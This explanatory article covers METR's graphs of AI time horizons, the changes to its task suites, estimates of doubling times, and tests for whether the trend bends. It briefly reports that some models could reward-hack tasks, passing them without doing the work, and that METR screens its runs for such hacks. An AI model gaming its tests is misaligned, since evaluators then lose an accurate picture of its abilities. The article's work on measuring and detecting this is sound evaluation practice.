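# Graphs of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and whether the trend bends

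## How the graphs are made, and what a knee would look like

Time-horizon graphs plot the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured in the working time a skilled person needs, against the models' release dates. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR first published the graph in March 2025 and has extended it since. The oldest model on it, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, is at two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is at about twelve hours. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the line for signs that the boom is tapering off or accelerating.

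Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, cannot supply such a line. Models reach near-perfect scores on a benchmark within a few years of its launch, and the harder one that replaces it has its own scale, so nobody can join the two sets of scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR gets round this. METR uses human working time as a common scale for easy and hard tests, presuming that a task that takes a person an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, which is 50% for the 50% horizon and 80% for the 80% horizon.

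### From a timed person to a dot on the graph

The method starts with a task suite, a fixed set of test tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps of a software developer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) or writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task. The wide range matters because METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to bracket the model's ability, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

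METR has rebuilt the task suite twice, and horizons from different editions are not quite comparable. The first edition, TH1, dates from March 2025. TH1.1, from January 2026, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this edition adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

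Next, METR times people doing the tasks. For the first suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours, mostly by software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists with about five years' experience on average. For the longer tasks, METR paid contractors bonuses for finishing and for beating others' times. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times differ by ratios (some take three times as long as others) and because it predicts the models' results better. Where no one had completed a task under timed conditions, the researchers estimated its length.

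The model then attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. METR has typically run each task six to eight times, recording each run as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at a human level of performance.

Now comes the statistical step. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards certain failure on very long ones:

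P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope. If t equals h, the inner bracket is zero and the probability is one half for any value of b. A larger b gives a sharper drop between the tasks a model can do and those it can't. Because the logarithms have base 2, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b). In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the same formula with natural logarithms and a slope β, which equals b divided by ln 2. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Each model has its own fit, so adding a new release doesn't move the older dots.

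The approach resembles the statistics of school examinations, except that examiners usually work out how hard a question is from who gets it right, whereas METR measures difficulty by how long the task takes humans. This is why the vertical axis can be in minutes and hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, will do as a worked example. Its figures on TH1 are history now, but they show the arithmetic. METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so b times the distance between the two horizons must equal ln 4, or 1.386. The distance is log₂ 289 − log₂ 27 = 3.42 doublings, which makes b about 0.41. A 16-hour task lasts 960 minutes and lies 1.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The formula gives

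P = 1 / (1 + exp(0.41 × 1.73)) ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. With this slope each doubling of length takes away only a third of the odds. The same curve predicts about 71% on a one-hour task, so a horizon of nearly five hours went together with failing almost three one-hour attempts in ten, and also with succeeding on a third of attempts at two days' work.

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. For models up to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days at the 50% level, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, and 204 days at the 80% level. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, so METR's choice of the 50% figure as its headline has little effect on the trend. A 99% horizon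 would be more useful to an employer, but measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a handful of faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

### What the horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often read it as the time the model works by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. A model could also run all night on a task that a person finishes in twenty minutes, without increasing its horizon.

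A model can complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours, so the phrase "longest task that the model can complete" in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is loose. The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the first suite. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

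A task's length also has to come from a single piece of work. METR notes that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

A model's time horizon describes only the kinds of tasks tested, and the most consequential misreading is to treat it as the length of every human job the model can do. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. METR's staff expect horizons across all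 economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even the software tasks are tidy, with clear instructions, automatic scoring, and no colleagues or customers involved.

The people timed to set the task lengths are also new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore succeeds in half its attempts at something like a new hire's first day of work on a well-described assignment.

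### Why an exponential always seems to have an elbow

If horizons doubled every 207 days forever, the growth rate would be the same at every date. But on a linear axis, where each centimetre stands for the same number of hours, the line would seem to stay near zero for years and then take off. If the chart ended at today's value, the curve would be at half the chart's height one doubling time before the right edge, at a quarter two doubling times before, and at 3% five doubling times before, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

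If you end the same chart two years earlier and stretch the axis to fill the page again, the curve looks the same, but the take-off appears two years earlier. The curve's height as a share of its height at the right edge is 2^(−s/D), where s is the time before the edge and D is the doubling time, so its shape doesn't depend on the calendar date. On a square chart ten doublings wide, the curve reaches an angle of 45 degrees about 2.8 doublings before the edge, or 19 months at this rate. The apparent date of the elbow therefore depends on where the chart ends. A reader would put it in August 2023 on a chart ending in March 2025, and in August 2021 on one ending in March 2023.

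A linear axis also hides any early bend. On a chart 30 centimetres tall with twelve hours at the top, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is a millimetre and a half above the bottom, and four years of earlier models are below it.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from four to eight. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose steepness depends only on the doubling time. A change in the growth rate therefore shows as a bend wherever it occurs, and the bend stays at the same date when later models are added. Fox switches to this axis for that reason in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, where he argues that horizons began to grow faster during 2024.

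### Four shapes on a logarithmic axis

A straight line means that the doubling time is constant. This is the simplest hypothesis, and METR found that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. On this axis, linear growth would flatten steadily, while a hyperbola would steepen until it reached infinity on a definite date.

In a level jump, the line moves up once and then continues at its old slope. A better scaffold that helped every later model equally would cause a level jump. Forecasts made from the old line would then be too low by a fixed ratio, and would predict each task length a fixed number of months too late.

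A knee is a lasting change of slope, in either direction. After one, forecasts from the old line get worse every month. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* claims that the slope turned upward in 2024, with horizons growing about threefold a year before then and about tenfold a year afterwards, so that the doubling time fell from roughly 230 days to 110. The same post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once one newer kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If the old slope did come back, a chart of the whole decade would show a jump in level spread over two or three years rather than a knee, so we can only tell later whether a change is lasting.

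If the trend curves continuously, each doubling takes a little less or a little more time than the one before, and there is no single date of change. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of them fit into ten times the length of the first. A trend that curves the other way would eventually level off, as a logistic trend does. (This logistic trend plots horizon against date, unlike the logistic curve of success against task length.) METR sees no evidence of such a slowdown in its series and declines to fit a logistic trend, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, and slight changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling a lot.

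These shapes are easy to tell apart in a finished drawing, but hard to tell apart while the data are still coming in. Suppose a series of models has reached a time horizon of one hour, and that horizon has been doubling every seven months. In the first case, it keeps doubling at that rate. In the second, a one-off gain doubles the horizon just after the start. In the third, the doubling time halves permanently. In the fourth, the horizon doubles once in the first seven months, twice in the next seven and three times in the seven after that.

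| Months from the start | Straight line | Level jump | Knee | Continuous curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |

After seven months, the jump and the knee give the same reading, and the curve is still on the straight line. After 21 months, the jump is far below the knee and the curve, which have reached the same value and differ only in the path between the dots.

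In November 2026 there was a dispute of this kind over a related graph, which tracks Anthropic's models by a single score computed from many benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), the blogger thezvi allows that the public models alone could support a level jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. But he thinks that reading fails once the company's unreleased internal models are included, and that the slope itself has risen.

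### What two points can and cannot show

A doubling time can be calculated from just two dots on the graph. In METR's TH1.1 figures, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.93 doublings, in the 877 days between the two releases, so the doubling time is about 148 days.

The 148-day figure is an average over the whole interval. It depends only on the two endpoints, so it would be the same if horizons had grown steadily, grown slowly until 2024 and then quickly, or jumped once and otherwise grown more gradually. Seeing a bend requires points in between. Lee puts the horizon of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at about 40 minutes. Adding o1 splits the single line into two, with a doubling time of roughly 180 days before it and roughly 100 days after, which looks like a knee.

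But o1 would have been exactly on the original line if its horizon were 68 minutes, only 1.7 times the estimated value, and METR says the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. Part of that error is common to all the models and would move the dots up or down together without changing the slopes. The rest could produce this bend even if the real trend were straight. A straight line has two unknowns, its height and its slope. A knee adds two more, the date of the change and the new slope, and a level jump also adds two, its date and its size. With three or four dots, either a knee or a jump can usually be made to fit, so the evidence for a knee has to include several models on each side of the supposed bend.

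## METR's graph from 2019 to November 2026

METR's graph has several models on each side of 2024, when Fox and others say the trend bends. But METR has changed the tasks twice while adding models, and the first change moved points already on the graph, lowering most of the older ones and raising the newer ones. Anyone looking for a bend therefore needs to know which version of the tasks each point is based on.

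### TH1, March 2025

Each of the three task collections in TH1 matters for a different part of the graph. SWAA, which METR wrote specially, contains the shortest tasks, single steps that take a few seconds. Without it the graph would effectively start in 2023. The 50% horizon is two seconds for GPT-2 (2019), nine seconds for GPT-3 (2020) and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 (2022), so these models would fail nearly everything in HCAST, whose tasks take from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, matters mainly for the newest models. The first four years of the seven-month trend therefore depend on three models and on tasks such as recognising a shell script.

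Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days covers models up to early 2025, the best of which, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. They also said growth might have been faster in 2024, though they had only six data points to go on, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR kept adding models to TH1 through 2025, until it had 33, of which it counts 17 as state of the art. Over the whole series, the doubling time was 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223. It was 165 days for models from 2023 onwards and 109 for those from 2024 onwards. The recent slope was therefore already steeper before METR changed any of the tasks.

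The 80% horizon rose much less than the 50% horizon in 2025. On TH1, the 50% horizon tripled in seven months, from 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April to 289 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The 80% horizon rose by about a third over the same period. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 for Opus 4.5. One commenter under tdo's post took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a forecast whose steepening curve had the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Someone who looked only at the 80% graph that December could reasonably have reported a slowdown, even though the 50% graph showed unusually fast growth that year.

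### TH1.1, January 2026

For the second edition, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the first paper, removed 15 tasks and altered 53 others. Of the resulting 228 tasks, 102 were unchanged. METR generally removed or altered a task because its instructions were confusing, its scoring program had errors, or a model could easily reward-hack it (pass without doing the work). It also revised the human time for 26 of the altered tasks.

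METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. It had timed people on six of the 14 such tasks in TH1, so the new suite added long tasks without increasing the number that have measured human times. The extra tasks did narrow the uncertainty. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

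METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, a platform it had built, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. The new platform came with a new scaffold, which alone could have shifted the dots, so METR ran five models on the old tasks on both platforms. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on Inspect, with GPT-4o's horizon falling from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, but the difference in its task scores was not statistically significant. METR also ran three models on the new tasks on both platforms, and their horizons were almost the same (116 minutes against 119 for o3, for example). METR concludes that the change of tasks, along with random variation between runs, explains most of the movement in the dots.

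METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, some were too far from the frontier to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for the March 2023 version and from 8.5 to 3.6 for the November 2023 version. The estimates for the newer models rose, from 94 minutes to 121 for o3, from 138 to 214 for GPT-5, and from 289 to 320 for Opus 4.5.

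TH1.1 gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a shorter horizon than TH1 did and GPT-5 a longer one, so the line between them is steeper. The doubling time between the two models is 148 days with the TH1.1 horizons but about 188 with the TH1 ones. The models and dates are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from how METR measured the horizons.

The fitted trends moved in the same way. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days), and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the full series it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to splice in the TH1 values for the three models before GPT-4 to calculate it. A straight line now fits the full series slightly less well. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, one of 131 days by 7, and one of 89 days by 17.

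The 131 days fall just inside TH1's interval for the same period, 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for a completely new draw of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so we would expect closer figures. METR's explanation is that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and that the new ones probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers TH1.1 the better suite and accepts a small change in what the graph measures. Statistical tests are needed to tell whether the steeper slope since 2024 is a real break, but how much steeper it is clearly depends on the tasks.

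Part of the apparent speed of progress in 2024 may be due to the tasks in METR's suite. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops this assumption and fits a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are barely harder for models, so a small improvement in a model raises its horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about five minutes on TH1.1, and Lee puts o1, from that December, at about 40, so the frontier crossed most of the flat range within 2024.

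### Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and the end of the range

METR added eight models to the graph between February and May 2026. Each took at least one to two weeks of work. METR first tries a model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then launches about a thousand runs on a larger test set. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and searches the runs for reward hacks by keyword, with language models and by hand. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

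Because of this workload, METR skips some releases. At the start of September 2026, the graph had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and its latest addition was nearly four months old. METR warns against treating the dots as a complete record of the most capable models. A gap between dots may reflect METR's workload rather than a pause in progress.

On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to 12 in March, according to the forum user tdko. The first figure was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added the same day as Opus 4.6, scored below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2. Another commenter in the same thread attributed both results to noise. Neither result is enough to show that the trend accelerated or reversed.

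Lee gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. That many doublings take about eleven months at the rate METR found for models since 2024, and two years at the seven-month rate. For GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, the top of each interval is just over four times the bottom.

The interval is wide because the model fails too few of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. A model with a 12-hour horizon passes most of those, so the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a small number of very long tasks, most of which have estimated lengths. Passing a few more or a few fewer of them can move the horizon by many hours. The Decoder had described the same weakness in December, when the upper bound for Opus 4.5 on TH1 was over 20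 hours, which METR regarded as probably noise.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph on 8 May 2026, at roughly 16 hours according to the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The same day, METR put a notice on the graph that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The 50% graph could then no longer show whether progress at the frontier was speeding up or slowing down, because any stronger model's measurement would have been above the reliable range.

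The 80% horizon stayed within that range for longer. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 63 minutes in February. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's figure for Mythos Preview as four hours. Opus 4.5 had been at 27 minutes on TH1 a few months earlier, so the 80% horizon rose about ninefold after a year of little change. The ninefold figure is rough because the suite changed, but that change alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The 80% horizon reached the level that *AI 2027* had predicted for the end of 2025, but some months late. The apparent slowdown in the 80% series did not last, which is a reason for caution about any bend based on three or four models at one success rate.

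| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval | 80% horizon | Suite for 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 s* | – | under 1 s* | TH1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 s* | – | 2 s* | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 s* | – | 10 s* | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 37 s | TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | – | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 20 min* | TH1.1 |
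| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 min | 58–170 min | 20 min* | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 25 min* | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 27 min* | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h* | 5–66 h* | 63 min | TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | about 16 h* | – | about 4 h* | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week* | – | – | TH2 |

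An asterisk marks a value that is not directly comparable with the unmarked values in its column. The figures for the first three models and the 80% horizons from 2025 are TH1 values. The 50% figure for Opus 4.6 and both figures for Mythos Preview date from after the March correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 16-hour figure is also at the edge of what the suite can measure. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is based on different tasks and comes from press reports.

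### The update of 20 November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues state both of their main conclusions in the title of the third edition, that the capabilities are improving rapidly and that they are getting harder to measure. They test public models only for abilities that would help speed up AI research and development, which is why METR added open-ended research work along with longer tasks of the familiar kind.

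Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the exponential trend continues on tasks that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

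A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or a tenfold increase per year. Whether this is an acceleration or a slowdown depends on the earlier figure used for comparison and the period it covers. Press accounts suggest a change of pace by giving four months as the doubling time on the original graph, but the original finding was seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. Four months is close to TH1.1's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. A doubling time of 110 days is shorter than that, but longer than TH1.1's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024.

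Astra's reported level, a working week of 40 hours, allows a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on TH1.1, and OpenAI began to release Astra 392 days after GPT-5. Starting from GPT-5, a doubling time of 196 days would put Astra at 14 hours, 131 days at 28 hours, and 89 days at 77 hours. A level of 40 hours implies a doubling time of about 112 days, very near the reported 110. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the inputs are uncertain. If the true figure for Astra were half or twice as large, the doubling time would be 158 or 87 days. GPT-5's own interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and the calculation compares horizons from two different suites and assumes that the working week is a 50% horizon. The reported level is compatible with both of the faster rates and is weak evidence against a return to the seven-month one.

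Timing people on tasks this long is difficult. If three people each spent 40 hours on every week-long task, the 2,529 hours of human work behind TH1 would cover only 21 tasks, even if nobody gave up. Newsroom America accordingly describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates. Kinniment and colleagues describe in one appendix how they estimated difficulty and used human baselines, and present diagnostics of the time horizons in another. Fithian had argued in October that people should read horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially once suites include longer tasks.

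Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias without more data from METR. If more skilled people did the harder tasks, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the graph indicates. This bias matters more as tasks get longer, because fewer people can finish them.

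### Tasks that need judgment

The open-ended tasks in the update test work that the earlier suites left out. In one, a model has to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. They can judge whether it is useful because designing evaluations is METR's own work, but no program can do the scoring for them. In another, models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments worse than people did.

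METR's ratings of the designs have still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent enough to meet the bar but still not be worth running. Faisal reports instead that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Both articles repeat other outlets' reporting, so METR's quoted grades deserve more weight than either summary.

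These grades cannot extend the graph. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are ordered, but nobody knows how far apart they are, so two grades given a year apart could fit steady, accelerating or slowing improvement. Estimating a time horizon requires pass-or-fail results on many tasks of different lengths. For evaluation design, an expert would have to judge each result, and two experts could disagree. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify.

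The gap between the two kinds of task matters because companies train models in a way that favours one of them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result immediately, and much less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's checkable tasks resemble those that such training can use, so a steep line on them is good evidence about similar work. Newsroom America describes the central question as how much of the gain carries over to other work.

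People who disagree about METR's graph agree on this limitation. Naam says automatic scoring selects clear-cut tasks and so makes AI look more capable than it is in practice, though he credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models fell short on them. Two days before the update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a similar gap inside the company, where agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October. A model with a 50% horizon of a full working week on METR's tasks would be expected to complete far more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours.

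## Statistical tests for a change in the trend

### The choice of window

The three doubling times that METR gives for TH1.1 (196, 131 and 89 days) differ only in whether the line starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. Each is a correct slope for its own set of models, so a forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 131 days, on the grounds that it better matches the period in which people have used frontier systems for research. That is a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms, which would multiply the horizon by about 330 in three years. A doubling time of 196 days would multiply it by 48. The paper allows for rates between 1.57 and 2.36, which excludes the full series' rate of 1.29.

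Doubling times estimated from short windows are also more sensitive to measurement error. METR (2026) puts the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling. Eighteen months of growth at the 89-day rate contain only about six doublings, so an error of one doubling in the total growth would put the doubling time anywhere from 77 to 106 days. Over the nearly seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, the same error would put the 196-day figure between 182 and 213 days. The fitting fault that METR corrected in March 2026 had made the line slightly too steep, because it tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Taking 20% off the newest horizons lengthens an 89-day doubling time to only about 94 days, so this fault explains little of the bend.

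Picking the start date after seeing the graph adds a bias to this noise. Dots scatter above and below any trend, and it's tempting to start a new trend line just after a run of low ones. The new line then begins too low and climbs too fast, while the low dots pull down the old line. On TH1.1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 for the version released eight months earlier, so a trend line that starts in 2024 starts at the end of a flat stretch. A fairer method is to choose the break with a fixed rule, then run the same rule on artificial data that has no break and count how often it finds one.

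### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran that check on a different measure of progress. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. It deals with the saturation of benchmarks without timing any people. The formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

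score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on the original scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%. The formula therefore accounts for the same gap in capability producing a difference of 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 24 on the hard one.

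Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with at least four benchmarks per model. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. The fit doesn't use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The capability scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI's public scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one original unit worth about 24 points.

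The index depends on which benchmarks people choose to write, and Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. For example, several Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires vision.

To look for a break, Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier models, with the joining point also set by the fit. They counted an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first. On artificial data where the pace did double and noise was moderate, the rule found the change within two or three months. On artificial data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. So even if the rule never missed a real acceleration, a detection would be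 only 2.6 times as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't.

In the real data, the fitted break is in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2. The result suggests that the trend bends, but the evidence is much weaker than a graph of two lines meeting at an angle makes it look.

The size of the change agrees with METR's graph. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon grows roughly exponentially with capability, by a factor of exp(3.69) per unit, so their two slopes correspond to doubling times of about 195 and 100 days. They fitted this conversion to METR's horizons, so the doubling times were bound to be roughly right, but the conversion didn't force the index to steepen by a similar factor and at a similar time to METR's trend.

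### Epoch AI's test on data held out of the fit

A flexible curve can always fit past data more closely than a straight line, so a close fit is poor evidence of a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead scored each curve on how well it predicted the results of models not yet included in the fit. It tried eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. In the equations for these curves, y is the measure and t is time.

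| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a change of slope together |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | A knee, if the data justify one |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual steepening |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady steepening |
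| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Steepening set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b exp(ct) | For horizons, a double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

The procedure tests how well each curve would have forecast later results. For METR's horizons, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024, predicted the horizons of later models and recorded the errors. They then added the next model and repeated these steps until the data ran out. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the following six months.

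They also prepared the data in four ways, because several releases close together can look like faster progress. One version used only models that set a new record, another used the main numbered releases of three companies, and two spread the records over calendar days. All four led to the same broad conclusions. Finally, they dropped observations in turn to see whether the winning curve changed, a check Epoch AI describes as a rough guide rather than a formal test.

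The straight line predicted less well than the best alternatives on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. The best curve across the three was the reasoning split, which combines a level jump with a knee. In it, reasoning models begin with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim a precise rate.

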